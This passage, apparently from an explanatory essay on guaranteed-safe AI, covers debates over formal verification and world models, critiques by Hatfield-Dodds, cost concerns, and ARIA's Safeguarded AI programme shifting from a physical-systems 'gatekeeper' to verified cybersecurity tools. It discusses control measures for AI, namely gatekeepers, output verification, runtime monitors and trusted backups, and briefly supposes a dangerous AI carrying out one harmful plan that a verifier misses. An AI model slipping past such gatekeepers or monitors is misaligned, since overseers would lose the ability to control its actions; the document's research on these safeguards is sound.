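A narrower specification can reduce how much science the model needs. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's example that engineers can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Engineers might also prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This is far easier than proving that a new sequence is harmless, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

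### A problem moved to the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, mainly objects that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier proposal that DNA synthesisers prove their products safe for humans, saying this would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may shorten that time greatly, but much of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

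Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, as Ariane's unstated velocity limit showed, but a clearly stated assumption can still be wrong. Threat modelling also complements formal modelling, because modellers can use a list of possible threats to identify which effects they must include.

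They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument has two weaknesses. The AI's own model might be spread across billions of numbers that no one can audit. And a dangerous AI needs to be right about only one harmful plan, while the verifier's model has to expose all of them.

Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a small AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs which ignore rounding are irrelevant to such a model. According to Kolly and Segerie, the largest networks these tools could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the problem in some cases by verifying the AI's output instead of the AI. If an AI proposes a timetable for a power station, the verifier can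 check the timetable without knowing how the AI produced it. This is harder for a policy that reacts to events, because the verifier must check the policy's response to every event the world model allows.

### Cost and missing prototypes

davidad agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, according to Kolly and Segerie. They are less optimistic. Major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and the plan needs AI systems close to human-level general intelligence to write the world model. They also knew of no simulation of any size that used davidad's framework for worst-case reasoning. Critics have since complained that there is still no small demonstration, for instance in a simple video game.

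In response to the objection about cost, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers could reuse the same specifications and verification methods for many AI systems, making each new check much cheaper. davidad agreed in 2022 that the work should start with worlds far simpler than ours. A demonstration is still needed. Success in a video game would show that the mathematics and the search can work together, but it would give almost no evidence about transfer to the physical world, because a game's programmers know all its rules.

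A runtime monitor with a trusted backup, which Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend, offers some protection if the model is wrong. As with aircraft, this works only if the warning comes early enough and a safe state exists. A grid operator, for example, can return to manual control within minutes, but there is no safe state to return to once a virus has been released, because it can't be recalled.

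### ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which davidad directed at first. The original aim was a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to prepare applications in physical systems, and planned a further £8.4 million for a second phase.

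AI then advanced faster than the programme's designers had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that the agency dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also announces that the agency cancelled the second phase for physical systems. The designers had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access through chat, but companies were already making high-risk models openly available.

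Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will instead build open-source tools that teams of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. It will apply them to cybersecurity first. Part of the evidence for this choice comes from HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

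The transfer problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because much of the plant is software that engineers can describe exactly. The helicopter tests were evidence that attackers could not take over the verified software, which is much easier to prove than that the helicopter would never crash. Assumptions about the surrounding hardware and unverified code can still be false, as Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems. ARIA's 2026 funding call therefore covers teams that try to break the verified components as well as teams that build them.

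The new plan keeps several parts of the original one. Ammann still wants a modelling language that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active in August 2026. The tools should check during operation whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety. For physical systems, the plan includes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

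The physical projects from the first phase are continuing to their scheduled end but have reported only early results. According to ARIA, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes an Oxford team's work on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to help balance the power grid. The team's 2026 results include a method for training large groups of these devices that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. The team also aims to extend its software to the gatekeeper workflow.
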